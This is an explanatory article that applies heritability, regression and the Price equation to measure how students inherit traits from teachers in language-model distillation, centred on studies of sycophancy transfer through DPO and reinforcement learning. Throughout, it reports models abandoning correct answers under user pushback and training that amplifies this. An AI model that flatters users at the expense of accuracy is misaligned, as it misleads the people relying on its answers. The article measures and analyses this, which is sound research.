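# Measuring how closely student models resemble their teachers in behaviour: heritability in model distillation

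## Heritability, distillation and the Price equation

Distillation trains one language model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A teacher and one student trained from it form a distillation pair. Developers mostly distil to save money, since a small student can learn much of what a large teacher does and cost far less to run. But the student may also pick up habits that nobody meant to pass on, such as how readily the teacher flatters users or which requests it refuses. Biologists have long measured this kind of resemblance by plotting a trait in offspring against the same trait in their parents, fitting a straight line and taking its slope. The same calculation can be applied to students and their teachers.

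### Ways of distilling, and the traits that may come along

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then samples one. Distillation can train the student on the teacher's text or on its token probabilities.

In sequence distillation, the teacher answers a set of prompts and the student trains on the answers as it would on any other text, which makes the teacher's wording more probable. Anyone who can query a model can do this. Logit distillation needs deeper access, because the student trains to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token (logits are the raw scores from which a model computes these probabilities). The mismatch is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all tokens of p·log(p/q), where p is the teacher's probability for a token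 and q is the student's. It is zero when the two probabilities are equal for every token. The choice of method can matter for habits. If a teacher refuses a certain request 70% of the time, one sampled answer shows only whether it refused that time, while the probabilities at the start of the answer roughly indicate the 70% rate.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text. ("Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the rule by which a system picks its outputs.) At each point in that text, the teacher computes its own probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. The student therefore learns from its own mistakes rather than from passages that only the teacher would have written.

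The experiments of 2025 and 2026 mostly concern sycophancy, refusal and stated values. Sycophancy is the tendency to side with the user at the expense of accuracy. A tester can score it as the share of questions on which a model gives up a correct answer once the user suggests a wrong one. Refusal is usually scored as the share of harmful requests that the model turns down, though models also refuse harmless ones. Stated values are what a model professes when asked, measured for instance by its average rating of a list of moral statements. These answers may not match what the model does when given a task. Each trait score is one number for one behaviour of one model on a fixed test. A different test would give a different number, and might rank the models differently.

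### Heritability as a share of variance

Broad-sense heritability is the fraction of the variation in a trait that is due to genetic differences. *Parent-offspring regression to estimate the heritability of an HIV-1 trait* (Bachmann, Turk and colleagues, 2017) applies that definition to set-point viral load, the level of virus in a patient's blood once it settles after the first phase of infection. This level varies widely between patients, partly because of the strain they caught and partly because of the patients themselves. When one patient infects another, the strain ideally passes on almost unchanged, so the donor's infection is in effect the single parent of the recipient's, which is its clone.

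The clonal case shows most clearly why the slope of a regression of offspring on parent can measure the inherited share of a trait's variance. The parent's trait is G + E, where G is the inherited part and E is everything else. The offspring's trait is G + E′, with the same G and a new E′ that is unrelated to G or E. The covariance of parent and offspring is then Var(G), because they share only G. The regression slope is that covariance divided by the variance of the parent's trait, or Var(G)/Var(G + E), which is the heritability. Bachmann and colleagues note that the slope equals the heritability by definition when the genomes are identical.

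In sexual reproduction, an offspring gets half its genes from each parent, so its covariance with one parent includes only half of the additive variance (the part due to genes whose effects add up). The slope on one parent is therefore half the heritability, and researchers have to double it, a rule that *Expression of Multiple Sexual Signals by Fathers and Sons* gives for barn swallows. The slope on the average of both parents needs no doubling, because averaging two unrelated parents also halves the variance of the parental value. *The Heritability of Shell Morphometrics in the Freshwater Pulmonate Gastropod Physa*, a study of snails, estimates narrow-sense heritability, the additive share of the variance, from the slope on this "midparent value".

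A student in an ordinary distillation pair has only one teacher, so the closest match is the clonal case, and the slope needs no correction for a second parent. Feldman and Cavalli-Sforza (1976), in *Cultural and Biological Evolutionary Processes, Selection for a Trait under Complex Transmission*, used a similar idea to model the spread of a skill. One of the two parents is the "teaching parent", whose own skill determines the child's chance of acquiring it. In their general model that chance also depends on the child's genotype, and in earlier work they had let the slope of child on parents vary with genotype. In distillation, the child's genotype corresponds to the student's base model, which is the model before the training under study. Two students with different base models may resemble the same teacher to different degrees, and a base model shared by teacher and student can make them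 alike even without that training.

The comparison with clones is imperfect, though, because the recipient of an HIV infection gets the donor's virus, whereas a distilled student gets only a sample of the teacher's text or probabilities, not a copy of its parameters. Frank (1997), in *The Price Equation, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem, Kin Selection, and Causal Analysis*, separates the share of the parents' variation that belongs to the transmissible part from the fidelity with which that part arrives in the offspring. A parent–offspring slope can combine the two, and in his standard model total heritability is their product. A slope of 0.4 could thus mean that students copy real differences in full, but that real differences make up only 40 per cent of the variation in the teachers' scores, the rest being noise in the test. It could equally mean that the test has no noise and students reproduce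 40 per cent of every difference. Reading a slope as fidelity therefore requires knowing the reliability of the scores, which is the share of measured variation that reflects real differences between models.

A share of variance lies between 0 and 1, but a slope can fall outside that range. It would be above 1 if students exaggerated their teachers' habits, and negative if they moved in the opposite direction. "Transmission slope" is therefore a safer name than "heritability" for the quantity in distillation, which is the change in the student's trait score associated with a one-unit difference in the teacher's. When a study has only two teachers, the transmission ratio is the slope between those two points, calculated by dividing the difference between the students' scores by the difference between the teachers' scores.

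Heritability and its analog can both vary. In the Swiss HIV Cohort Study, Bachmann and colleagues estimated the heritability of the same trait at 8 to 46 per cent, depending on how closely two viruses had to match, and how well supported the match had to be, before the patients counted as a pair. The strictest limit on genetic distance gave 32 to 46 per cent. They conclude that heritability is a property of the population in which it is measured. By the same reasoning, a transmission slope estimated from teachers that range from candid to grossly sycophantic may not hold among teachers that are all only mildly sycophantic.

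### The Price equation

A slope describes how students' behaviour varies with their teachers' behaviour. The change in average behaviour from one generation of models to the next also depends on how many students each teacher has. Biologists account for this with the Price equation, an identity that Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives in a few lines from definitions alone.

Take a set of teachers, each of which makes up a share q of the set. With N teachers that count equally, q is 1/N. Let q′ be the share of all students that come from a given teacher. The teacher's weight is w = q′/q, so a teacher with twice the average number of students has a weight of 2. (Biologists call this relative fitness. It has nothing to do with the numerical parameters of a neural network, which also go by the name of weights.) Since the shares q′ add up to 1, the mean weight E(w) is always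 1. Now let z be a teacher's trait score, z′ the average score of its students, and Δz the difference z′ − z. The average over all students is E(wz′), and the rest is rearrangement:

total change = E(wz′) − E(z)

total change = E(wz) − E(z) + E(wΔz)

total change = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

The last line follows because Cov(w, z) is E(wz) − E(w)·E(z), and E(w) is 1.

The selection term, Cov(w, z), is positive when high-scoring teachers have more students than low-scoring ones. It would remain even if every student copied its teacher exactly. The transmission term, E(wΔz), is the average difference between students and their own teachers, with each teacher weighted by its number of students.

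Because the equation follows from definitions, it predicts nothing by itself. Critics have compared it to the old joke about the footballer who says his team will win the next match by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts the comparison but argues that a child learning the game needs to be told exactly that. The equation defines selection and transmission for any two collections of things related by descent, and we need those definitions before we can measure either.

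A made-up example with four teachers shows how the calculation works. Suppose the teachers are scored on a sycophancy test, and developers prefer the more flattering ones and train more students from them.

| Teacher's score z | Students' score z′ | Weight w | Δz | wΔz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 0.4 | +6 | +2.4 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 24 | 1.2 | −6 | −7.2 |
| 40 | 28 | 1.6 | −12 | −19.2 |
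| Mean: 25 | Mean: 22 | Mean: 1 | Mean: −3 | Mean: −6 |

The mean of wz is 30 and the mean of z is 25, so selection contributes +5. The transmission term is −6, so the total change is −1. Averaging the scores directly gives the same result, since the students average 24 and the teachers average 25. Someone who compared only those two averages would miss the larger, opposing effects of selection and transmission.

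### Where the slope enters

In the table, every 10 points between teachers go with 4 points between students. The transmission slope is 0.4, a number that appears in neither +5 nor −6. To find its place, write each student score as a straight line plus an error,

z′ = a + bz + e

where b is the slope, a the intercept and e whatever the line misses for that teacher. Least squares makes the errors average zero and leaves them uncorrelated with z. Substituting this for z′ in E(wz′) − E(z) gives

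total change = b·Cov(w, z) + [a + (b − 1)·mean z] + Cov(w, e)

*The Price Equation and Extended Inheritance* uses an equivalent form, from the philosopher Samir Okasha, to compare genetic inheritance with epigenetic, behavioural and symbolic kinds. The product b·Cov(w, z) is the breeder's equation, which animal and plant breeders use to estimate how far a population will respond to selection. The bracket is the mean shift, the average difference between students and teachers, counting each teacher once. Cov(w, e) measures any tendency for heavily used teachers to have students above or below the line. Most work in population genetics keeps only the breeder's equation. That would be rash with language models, since a round of training can move every student in the same direction whoever the teacher was.

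In the worked case the intercept is 12. The response to selection is 0.4 × 5 = +2, the mean shift is 12 − 0.6 × 25 = −3, and the errors are all zero, so the total is −1 as before. The transmission term of −6 is scattered across this form. Collecting its pieces gives

E(wΔz) = (b − 1)·Cov(w, z) + mean shift + Cov(w, e)

which is −3 − 3 + 0. It takes the intercept and the weights as well as the slope to get there.

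Three variations on the table show that the transmission term depends on more than the slope. If the intercept rises from 12 to 18 and the slope stays at 0.4, the students score 22, 26, 30 and 34, and the transmission term is exactly zero. If every student instead scores 6 points less than its teacher, the slope is 1 and the transmission term is −6, as in the original table. If the original scores are kept but the weights are reversed, so that the least sycophantic teacher has the most students, the transmission term goes from −6 to 0 although no model has changed.

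A slope alone therefore doesn't show whether distillation makes models more or less sycophantic. A study also has to report the mean shift to show this, though the mean shift alone doesn't show whether the choice of teacher made any difference. Part of the mean shift may come from the training procedure, and an experimenter can estimate that part by using a control teacher prepared in the same way as the others but without the trait.

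The direction of the regression also matters when the trait varies more in one group than in the other. When Bachmann and colleagues assigned the roles of donor and recipient at random in simulated data, their heritability estimates did not change, because the trait varies about as much among recipients as among donors. In the worked case, however, students vary much less than their teachers, and regressing teachers on students would give a slope of 2.5.

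Heywood (2005), in *An Exact Form of the Breeder's Equation*, divides the total into five parts instead of three. The first is the linear response to selection, with heritability defined as the slope of mean offspring on parent. Three more are biases in transmission, one of which Heywood calls "constitutive" and the other two "induced". The fifth is a spurious response to selection, which arises when a parent's fitness covaries with something in the offspring that the parent's own trait does not predict. The three-term version is also exact. If both use the same slope, Heywood's other four parts must add up to the mean shift plus Cov(w, e), so the five-part version only breaks that remainder down further. A handful of distillation pairs rarely provides enough data to estimate all five parts, but two of Heywood's conclusions still apply. The first is that the share of additive variance is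 best regarded as an approximation to the offspring–parent slope, and not the reverse. This suits distillation, where there are no genes whose variance one could measure. The second is that one can estimate the slope either before selection or after it, among the parents as they actually reproduce. Heywood prefers the slope after selection because the response depends on the selected parents and not on the whole parent population.

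Okasha and Otsuka argue in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* that reading the equation's terms as causal effects requires assumptions the equation does not supply. In the example, that reading would mean that selection raised sycophancy by 5 points and transmission lowered it by 6. Their method is to compare the actual change with what would have happened under different conditions. If all four teachers had had the same number of students, the change would have been the mean shift of −3 instead of −1, so uneven use of the teachers made a difference of +2, not +5. If every student had copied its teacher exactly, the change would have been +5 instead of −1, so imperfect copying made a difference of −6. The two differences do not sum to the total change because both include an overlap of −3, which arises because the teachers with the most students were also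 the ones whose students fell furthest below them.

Even these answers assume that one can change the number of students without changing anything else. Okasha and Otsuka's counterexample is an imagined gene that raises fertility and also draws its carriers towards a region with high radiation, where their offspring mutate more. An everyday equivalent in distillation is that developers give their most capable teachers more students and also train those students for longer. If longer training reduces sycophancy, the weights then covary with the errors, and the slope and the mean shift would no longer represent separate mechanisms.

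Parents without offspring pose a smaller difficulty because they have no z′. The original equation gives them a weight of zero, which removes them. In the regression form they still count towards the mean shift and the slope, so biologists must either adopt some convention for the missing value or leave these parents out. Okasha and Otsuka think the right value is the one the offspring would have had, which nobody can observe in nature. With models, the experimenter can observe it by training the missing student.

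### What counts as the population

When learners do the copying, selection and transmission often pull in opposite directions. El Mouden, André, Morin and Nettle published a general cultural version of the Price equation in 2014. In it, a person's ancestors are the people they learned from, however many and however unequal their influence, and fitness is influence on learners. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, simulates 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each newcomer learning from five predecessors. In one simulation, learners prefer to learn from virtuosos with intricate, unpredictable songs, so selection favours complexity. But they forget the surprising turns and fill in something plainer, so the songs get simpler over the generations. Nettle gets nearly the same curve when learners choose whom to copy at random and copy with the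 same kind of loss, and again when they copy faithfully but favour simple songs. Telling whether selection or transmission produced the trend in the average therefore requires knowing who learned from whom.

Nettle also asks what the individuals in such a population are. They could be people, or they could be renditions of a song, each descended from earlier renditions, with the singers as part of the environment. Language models allow the same choice, and the meaning of the terms depends on it.

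In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) study reinforcement learning rather than distillation. A model writes several answers to a question, a program rewards the good ones, and training makes similar answers more probable. Each member of the population is a prompt paired with a completion, the text the model writes in reply. Its weight is its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. A completion's sycophancy score does not depend on which version of the model produced it, so the transmission term for sycophancy is zero and every change in average sycophancy comes from selection among completions.

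They use this to explain how training can strengthen a trait that the reward does not target, which they call trait hitchhiking. In a toy system with 8,192 possible prompt-answer pairs, an unrewarded trait rose when it was positively correlated with the rewarded quality and fell when the correlation was negative. They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic, rewarding only correctness. The prompts included a suggested answer that was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the condition, and a control condition had no suggestions. They measured sycophancy on 512 questions, each asked with two different wrong suggestions, by comparing how often the model chose a given wrong answer when it was suggested and when the other one was.

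With correct suggestions at 50 per cent, one of the three runs ended up following almost every wrong suggestion. At 75 per cent and at 90 per cent, two of the three did. With rarer correct suggestions, or none, the effect stayed near zero. Averaged over runs, the selection term summed over 100 updates came within 0.016 of the measured change in every condition. Because the Price equation is an identity, this agreement only tests the sampling. The split between runs in the same condition matters more because it means that luck in training can decide whether a model becomes sycophantic. An experimenter with only one student per teacher could not tell this luck from inheritance.

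Traits inside the network are harder to analyse because a direction in the model's internal activity that represents a concept can rotate during training, which changes the score of the same completion. Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 internal features of another small model and kept the transmission term at zero by training only the layers after the one they measured. They advise against expecting the term to be zero in realistic training.

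The Price equation divides the change differently when the population consists of whole models rather than completions. If one teacher flatters in 40 per cent of its answers and its one student flatters in 30 per cent, the teacher's weight is 1 by definition, so there is no selection and the whole fall of 10 percentage points is transmission. With completions as the population, the same fall is all selection, because each completion stays the same but the student gives less probability to the flattering ones than the teacher did. Both accounts are correct, but the transmission slope belongs to the one that treats models as the individuals, because it requires several teachers with different scores and at least one student for each.

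That account has its own limit. Nettle, following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, points out that something with too many parents has, for practical purposes, no parents. A student trained on one teacher's answers has a clear parent, but a model trained on web pages that contain the output of dozens of other models does not, so a slope on any one of them would mean little.

### When the relation is not a straight line

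One objection to fitting a straight line is that the relation may be curved, and van Veelen (2024) develops it thoroughly in *The Generalized Price Equation*. He criticises the regression of fitness on the trait, which Price and many others put in place of Cov(w, z), but his argument applies equally to the regression of offspring on parents. One can write a Price-like equation for a straight line, a parabola or a cubic, and the coefficient on the linear term will nearly always differ between them. All of them hold exactly for any data, so that is no reason to prefer one. Van Veelen argues that such an equation has a meaningful interpretation only if the data came from the kind of model it presupposes, and that we need ordinary statistics to determine which kind that is.

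Gardner had already answered objections of this sort. He points out that the Price equation does not assume linearity. The least-squares slope of fitness on the trait, multiplied by the variance of the trait, equals the selection term even when the line fits badly. The regression of students on teachers also holds as arithmetic, because e includes anything the line misses.

Both points show up if the four teachers keep their scores and weights but their students score 10, 10, 10 and 40, as might happen with a habit that is passed on only when it is strong. The fitted slope is 0.9 and the intercept is −5. The response to selection is then +4.5 and the mean shift is −7.5. Because the weights happen to be uncorrelated with the errors, these add up to exactly the right total, −3. But a slope of 0.9 suggests nearly faithful inheritance, even though the three lower-scoring teachers produced students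 with the same score. For a new teacher with a score of 25, the line predicts a student score of 17.5, although the teachers at 20 and 30 both produced students that scored 10. The choice of weighting now matters too, since the slope is 1.2 when estimated after selection, as Heywood prefers. Gardner is right about the identity, but Van Veelen is right about the use most people have for a slope, which is to predict the scores of students that nobody has trained yet.

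Complete data does not settle the matter either. Van Veelen describes a population of two in which the individual with a certain gene has two offspring and the one without it has none. The slope of fitness on the gene is exactly 2, but this is not evidence of what the gene does. A transmission ratio has much the same problem. A line always fits two points exactly, so there is no leftover error that could reveal a curve or an unlucky training run.

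## Sycophancy: fifteen students regressed on their teachers

With more than two teachers, students' scores can deviate from the fitted line, and smaller deviations mean that the teachers' scores predict the students' scores better. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, ran this kind of regression with nine teachers and fifteen newly trained students. But each student had two teachers, one to imitate and one to move away from, so we should be careful about interpreting the fitted coefficient as heritability.

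### Preference optimization with two teachers

Preference optimization trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label that marks one answer as better. Earlier methods first trained a separate model to predict the labels and then used its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single loss function can replace both steps. Their method, DPO, minimises

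loss = −ln σ(β·ln[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β·ln[π(l)/π₀(l)])

where w is the preferred answer and l the rejected one. The model in training gives an answer the probability π, and the same model gave it the probability π₀ before training began. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the constant β controls how strongly the loss holds the model to its starting point. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Each update pushes the first up and the second down, and pushes hardest on pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round.

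The label can come from a person or another model, or it can depend only on which model wrote the answer. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) introduced delta learning, in which a larger model writes every preferred answer and a smaller model from the same family writes every rejected one. This assumes that the larger model's answer is better, and a GPT-4o judge agreed on 80.5% of the pairs checked. The preferred answers need not be better than what the student can already write, because the student learns from the difference between the preferred and rejected answers.

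In a toy experiment by Geng and colleagues, the student initially used an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer. Ordinary training on answers with three headings lowered that to 4.4. DPO with three-heading answers preferred over two-heading answers raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading, and reversing the preference cut it to 1.1. When both answers had three headings, the average barely moved. DPO had taught the student to use more headings rather than to use three, so it ended up far beyond anything in its training data. A student of two teachers can overshoot the preferred teacher in the same way.

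The Allen Institute for AI used delta learning to train its open model OLMo 3. For the version that reasons at length before answering, *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that further training to imitate a strong model, Qwen3-32B, made performance worse. The same Qwen3-32B answers became useful for training again when paired with poorer ones.

### Nine teachers and one starting checkpoint

Blank and colleagues began with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. Its sycophancy rate was 12.5% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT, ordinary training on example answers), 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after a final round of reinforcement learning. Nearly half of the DPO data came from delta learning, in which Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answers and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones. For most of the rest, GPT-4.1 picked a better and a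 worse answer from a pool of 23 models. Training on the delta-learning data alone took the rate to 38.1%, and training on the data judged by GPT-4.1 alone took it to 21.1%.

The test is a two-turn conversation in which the model answers a multiple-choice question from MMLU, a standard exam-style benchmark, and the user then objects. The objection takes one of 11 forms, ranging from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." The user never suggests another answer, but in some forms cites an authority, such as a textbook or an expert. The trait score is the share of conversations in which the model changes its correct answer to an incorrect one, averaged over the 11 forms.

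Every model faced the same 1,000 questions, all of which it had answered correctly in the first turn. Only 1,032 of MMLU's 14,042 test questions met that condition for all 49 models and checkpoints in the study. Without this filter, a strong model would have to defend its answers to harder questions than a weak one. The filter also leaves mostly easy factual questions, so the score measures yielding on things the models know well. Other tests can give different results. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found that the same DPO stage added only 2 to 4 points on three other tests.

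For the regression, the nine teachers wrote new answers to OLMo 3's delta-learning prompts.

| Teacher | Sycophancy rate (%) | MMLU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.7 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.3 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.6 | 79.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 46.4 | 55.9 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 27.1 | 71.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 24.2 | 37.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.3 | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.9 | 63.8 |

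Each student started from the same OLMo 3 SFT checkpoint, at 12.5%, and learned from one ordered pair of teachers from the same family. The appendix lists 16 such students, apparently the fifteen new ones plus the student of OLMo 3's original pair.

### The regression and its log-ratio

Blank and colleagues regressed the student's sycophancy rate on ln(s_C/s_R), where s_C is the rate of the preferred ("chosen") teacher and s_R that of the rejected one. They report an R² of 0.76, which means that the line accounts for 76% of the variation among students. The rates in their appendix are enough to recompute the line. With all 16 students it has an R² of 0.77 and the equation

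student's rate = 16.2 + 6.4·ln(s_C/s_R)

in percentage points. Doubling the preferred teacher's rate while the other stays put goes with a rise of about 4.4 points in the student.

The logarithm comes from DPO itself. Take two answers, one by teacher C and one by teacher R, and ask how likely it is that C wrote the first. If p_C and p_R are the probabilities that each teacher gives to an answer, the odds are p_C(first)·p_R(second) to p_C(second)·p_R(first). Their logarithm is

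ln[p_C(first)/p_R(first)] − ln[p_C(second)/p_R(second)]

DPO assumes that the log-odds of one answer being preferred over another equal the difference between their rewards. When C writes every preferred answer, the reward that fits the labels best is therefore ln(p_C/p_R), which is higher the more likely C is than R to have written the answer. Blank and colleagues then replace the probabilities of whole answers with the rates at which the two teachers yield to pushback.

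That last step is a bold approximation. The reward describes answers to the training prompts, almost none of which contain pushback, while s_C and s_R come from conversations that are mostly pushback. The argument also doesn't imply a straight line for the student's rate. If it held exactly for yielding, DPO would multiply the student's odds of yielding by some factor, so the rate could never go below zero, but the fitted line predicts −3.8% for the student that preferred Qwen3-0.6B over Qwen3-32B.

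The coefficient of 6.4 gives points in the student per unit of a logarithm that compares two teachers, not per point in one teacher, so it is not a transmission slope. With the rejected teacher held fixed, one extra point in the preferred teacher implies about 6.4/s_C extra points in the student, which is 1.2 points for a teacher at 5.3%, 0.5 for one at 13.6% and 0.14 for one at 46.4%. The line therefore implies that students exaggerate differences among mildly sycophantic teachers and only faintly copy differences among highly sycophantic ones. It also implies that doubling every teacher's sycophancy would leave the students unchanged, because the ratios would stay the same, whereas an ordinary parent–offspring slope would imply no change only if it were zero.

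### Swapping the labels

Training on the same answers with the labels reversed gives the most direct evidence that the teachers matter. With Qwen3-32B preferred over Qwen3-0.6B, the student's sycophancy rate was 35% according to the main text and 38.1% in the appendix. With Qwen3-0.6B preferred, it was 0.6%, about 12 points below the starting checkpoint. Both students saw the same prompts and answers, so the difference must come from the labels or from random variation in training.

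These two students give a rough transmission ratio, which is the difference between the students divided by the difference between their parents. If the preferred teacher counts as the parent, the parents' rates differ by 13.0 points and the students' by 34.4 or 37.5, depending on the figure used, so the ratio is 2.6 or 2.9. This calculation uses only two students and attributes the whole difference to the preferred teacher, although swapping the labels changes the rejected teacher too. The swap moves the gap s_C − s_R from +13 to −13, a change of 26 points, and dividing by 26 instead halves the ratio to 1.3 or 1.4.

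Blank and colleagues trained students in both orders for five other pairs of teachers, and the same calculation gives very different results for those pairs. The table uses the appendix figures throughout.

| Larger and smaller teacher | Teachers' rates (%) | Student, larger preferred (%) | Student, smaller preferred (%) | Transmission ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-0.6B | 13.6, 0.6 | 38.1 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
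| Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-0.6B | 5.3, 0.6 | 36.5 | 0.2 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-0.6B | 6.7, 0.6 | 28.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.9, 24.2 | 22.2 | 5.1 | 0.8 |
| OLMo-2-32B, OLMo-2-7B | 27.1, 46.4 | 11.9 | 17.9 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-4B | 5.3, 6.7 | 24.5 | 6.6 | −12.8 |

The last ratio is so extreme because its two teachers differ by only 1.4 points. The other ratios still range from 0.3 to 7.7, so no single slope in percentage points describes these students. The overshoot is clear, though. A student that learned to prefer Qwen3-14B's answers over Qwen3-0.6B's yields in more than one conversation in three, while Qwen3-14B itself yields in about one in twenty.

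Ordinary imitation produced a smaller effect. Blank and colleagues also tried sequence distillation, training the starting checkpoint on only the preferred answers in the full OLMo 3 preference data. The rate rose 8.8 points, from 12.5% to 21.3%, compared with 19.1 points for DPO on the same data. The comparison isn't perfectly even, since the imitation run used a learning rate five times as high, but a higher rate would more likely enlarge its effect than shrink it. Six other methods that learn from both preferred and rejected answers ended at or above DPO's level. One of them, APO-Down, damaged its student, which gave no readable answer in nearly half of the second turns. The results from the other five make it unlikely that DPO's larger effect is due to something peculiar to its formula.

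The effect also appeared in a student with a different base model, Tülu 3, which is derived from Llama 3.1. Its developers' own DPO stage, in which GPT-4o judged answers from many models, had lowered sycophancy from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues replaced those answers with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the rate rose to 27.0%. Whether DPO raises or lowers sycophancy can therefore depend on which models write the answers.

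### No small set of examples carries the effect

OLMo 3's preference data make a student this much more sycophantic, so Blank and colleagues looked for flattery in them. The data contain about 260,000 pairs of answers, only 4% of which come from conversations of more than one turn. The user corrects a matter of fact in 11 cases, and in none of these does the preferred answer wrongly accept the correction while the rejected one doesn't.

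More subtly, the labels might reward agreement in general. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benade and Procaccia, 2026) argues that biased preference labels lead a reward to favour agreement, and that optimization then amplifies the effect. To test for this, Blank and colleagues had a language model judge how strongly each answer endorsed the user's position. It found agreement in 5.9% of preferred answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed something false, the label favoured that answer only 10.6% of the time. If the students had learned what these labels reward on the surface, they should have become slightly less sycophantic.

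The next two searches used the models' internal computations. The first measured the average change in internal activity between the SFT and DPO checkpoints on the test questions, then looked for training pairs whose preferred and rejected answers differed in the same direction. In earlier work, dropping the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs had removed 63% of a different unwanted behaviour. Here, dropping as many as 60,000 had little effect on sycophancy. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) repeated the search with their own probe and found that removing 30,000 pairs reduced sycophancy by a small but statistically significant amount. Their language-model judge labelled under 1% of the examples sycophantic, and more of those were rejected answers than preferred ones.

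The second search used logit-linear selection, which Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*. It starts from an instruction that produces the behaviour, in this case one telling the model to give way under social pressure. It then scores each training pair by how much the instruction raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Students trained on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs were at most 3 points more sycophantic than students trained on 25,000 random pairs, and with OLMo 3's own training settings there was no difference. The method did work on an older preference dataset not built with delta learning, so the failure is probably due to the data rather than the method.

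With random subsets, by contrast, sycophancy rose with the size of the subset. The student reached 14.3% with 10,000 delta-learning pairs, 27.3% with 50,000 and 33.0% with 100,000. The effect seems to accumulate from small contributions spread over most of the data. This result is consistent with the student picking up traces of its teachers' sycophancy from neutral text. It is equally consistent with the student learning to write like a large model instead of a small one and becoming more sycophantic as a by-product, because the data would contain no flattery in that case either.

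### Sycophancy, size or quality

All 16 students started from the same checkpoint, with the same base model and earlier training, so differences between student bases cannot explain the correlation, as they could in any survey of existing models. The experimenters also chose each student's teachers. It is therefore reasonable to say that the teachers' answers caused the differences between students, apart from any effect of chance (the appendix lists only one student for each ordered pair). The regression doesn't establish which property of the teachers was responsible.

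The teachers' size could also explain the result. Blank and colleagues note that larger and more capable models are often more sycophantic, and their table of teachers shows this pattern for Llama and, with one exception, for Qwen3. Regressing the same 16 students on the log-ratio of the teachers' parameter counts, taken from the model names, gives an R² of 0.82. Using the gap in MMLU accuracy, a crude measure of quality, gives 0.80. Both are slightly higher than the 0.77 for sycophancy. When the regression includes the log-ratios of both sycophancy and size, R² rises to 0.86 and the sycophancy coefficient falls from 6.4 to 2.8. The original correlation is therefore no reason to prefer the teachers' sycophancy to their size as the explanation.

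The fit also depends heavily on one teacher, Qwen3-0.6B, which is in six of the 16 pairs. Its rate of 0.6% puts those six at the two ends of the line, where they have the most influence. Among the other ten students, the coefficient hardly changes, at 6.2, but the log-ratio of sycophancy explains only 18% of the variation, compared with 50% for the log-ratio of size.

The more useful evidence comes from the two pairs in which the smaller teacher was the more sycophantic one. They point in opposite directions:

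- OLMo-2-7B yields far more often than OLMo-2-32B. The student that preferred the 7B model reached 17.9%, and the student that preferred the 32B model stayed at 11.9%. The sycophancy regression predicts 20% and 13%, which is close. The size regression predicts 8% and 23%, which has the order wrong.
- Qwen3-4B yields slightly more often than Qwen3-14B. Here the student that preferred the larger model reached 24.5% and the other fell to 6.6%. The size regression predicts 22% and 9%, and the sycophancy regression predicts 15% and 18%.

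Both influences may matter, with the teachers' sycophancy having the stronger effect when they differ by 19 points and something related to size having the stronger effect when they differ by 1.4. The two smallest Llama models are consistent with this. They are almost equally sycophantic, at 26.3% and 24.2%, yet preferring the 3B model over the 1B model raised the student's sycophancy from 12.5% to 21.9%. But two conflicting pairs are very weak evidence that the stronger influence depends on how much the teachers differ in sycophancy.

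Nobody has shown how size could raise sycophancy except through the teacher's own sycophancy. One possible explanation is that the student gets better at following instructions. "Correct yourself immediately" is an instruction as well as an objection, so the student may simply be doing what it was told. Delta learning does improve instruction following. In one run by Geng and colleagues, it raised a student's score on a test of that skill from 71.3 to 78.6. Fel and colleagues repeated OLMo 3's DPO stage with a penalty on the model's use of an internal direction associated with sycophancy. The model kept most of the benchmark gains while its sycophancy stayed near its starting level. Capability can therefore improve without much increase in sycophancy, but this doesn't show where the sycophancy came from in the unpenalised run.

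Taking both teachers from one family also keeps other differences between families from being mistaken for sycophancy. The three Llama teachers average 32% sycophancy and the four Qwen3 teachers under 7%, but the families differ in writing style and training data too. If Blank and colleagues had preferred a Llama model over a Qwen3 model, the student might have picked up any of these differences, and the regression would have attributed their effects to sycophancy. Within a family, though, models differ mainly in size and in what comes with size, so size remains the most prominent difference between the two teachers. Pairing Qwen3-32B with OLMo-2-32B, which have the same nominal size and rates of 13.6% and 27.1%, would avoid the size problem but bring back the differences between families.

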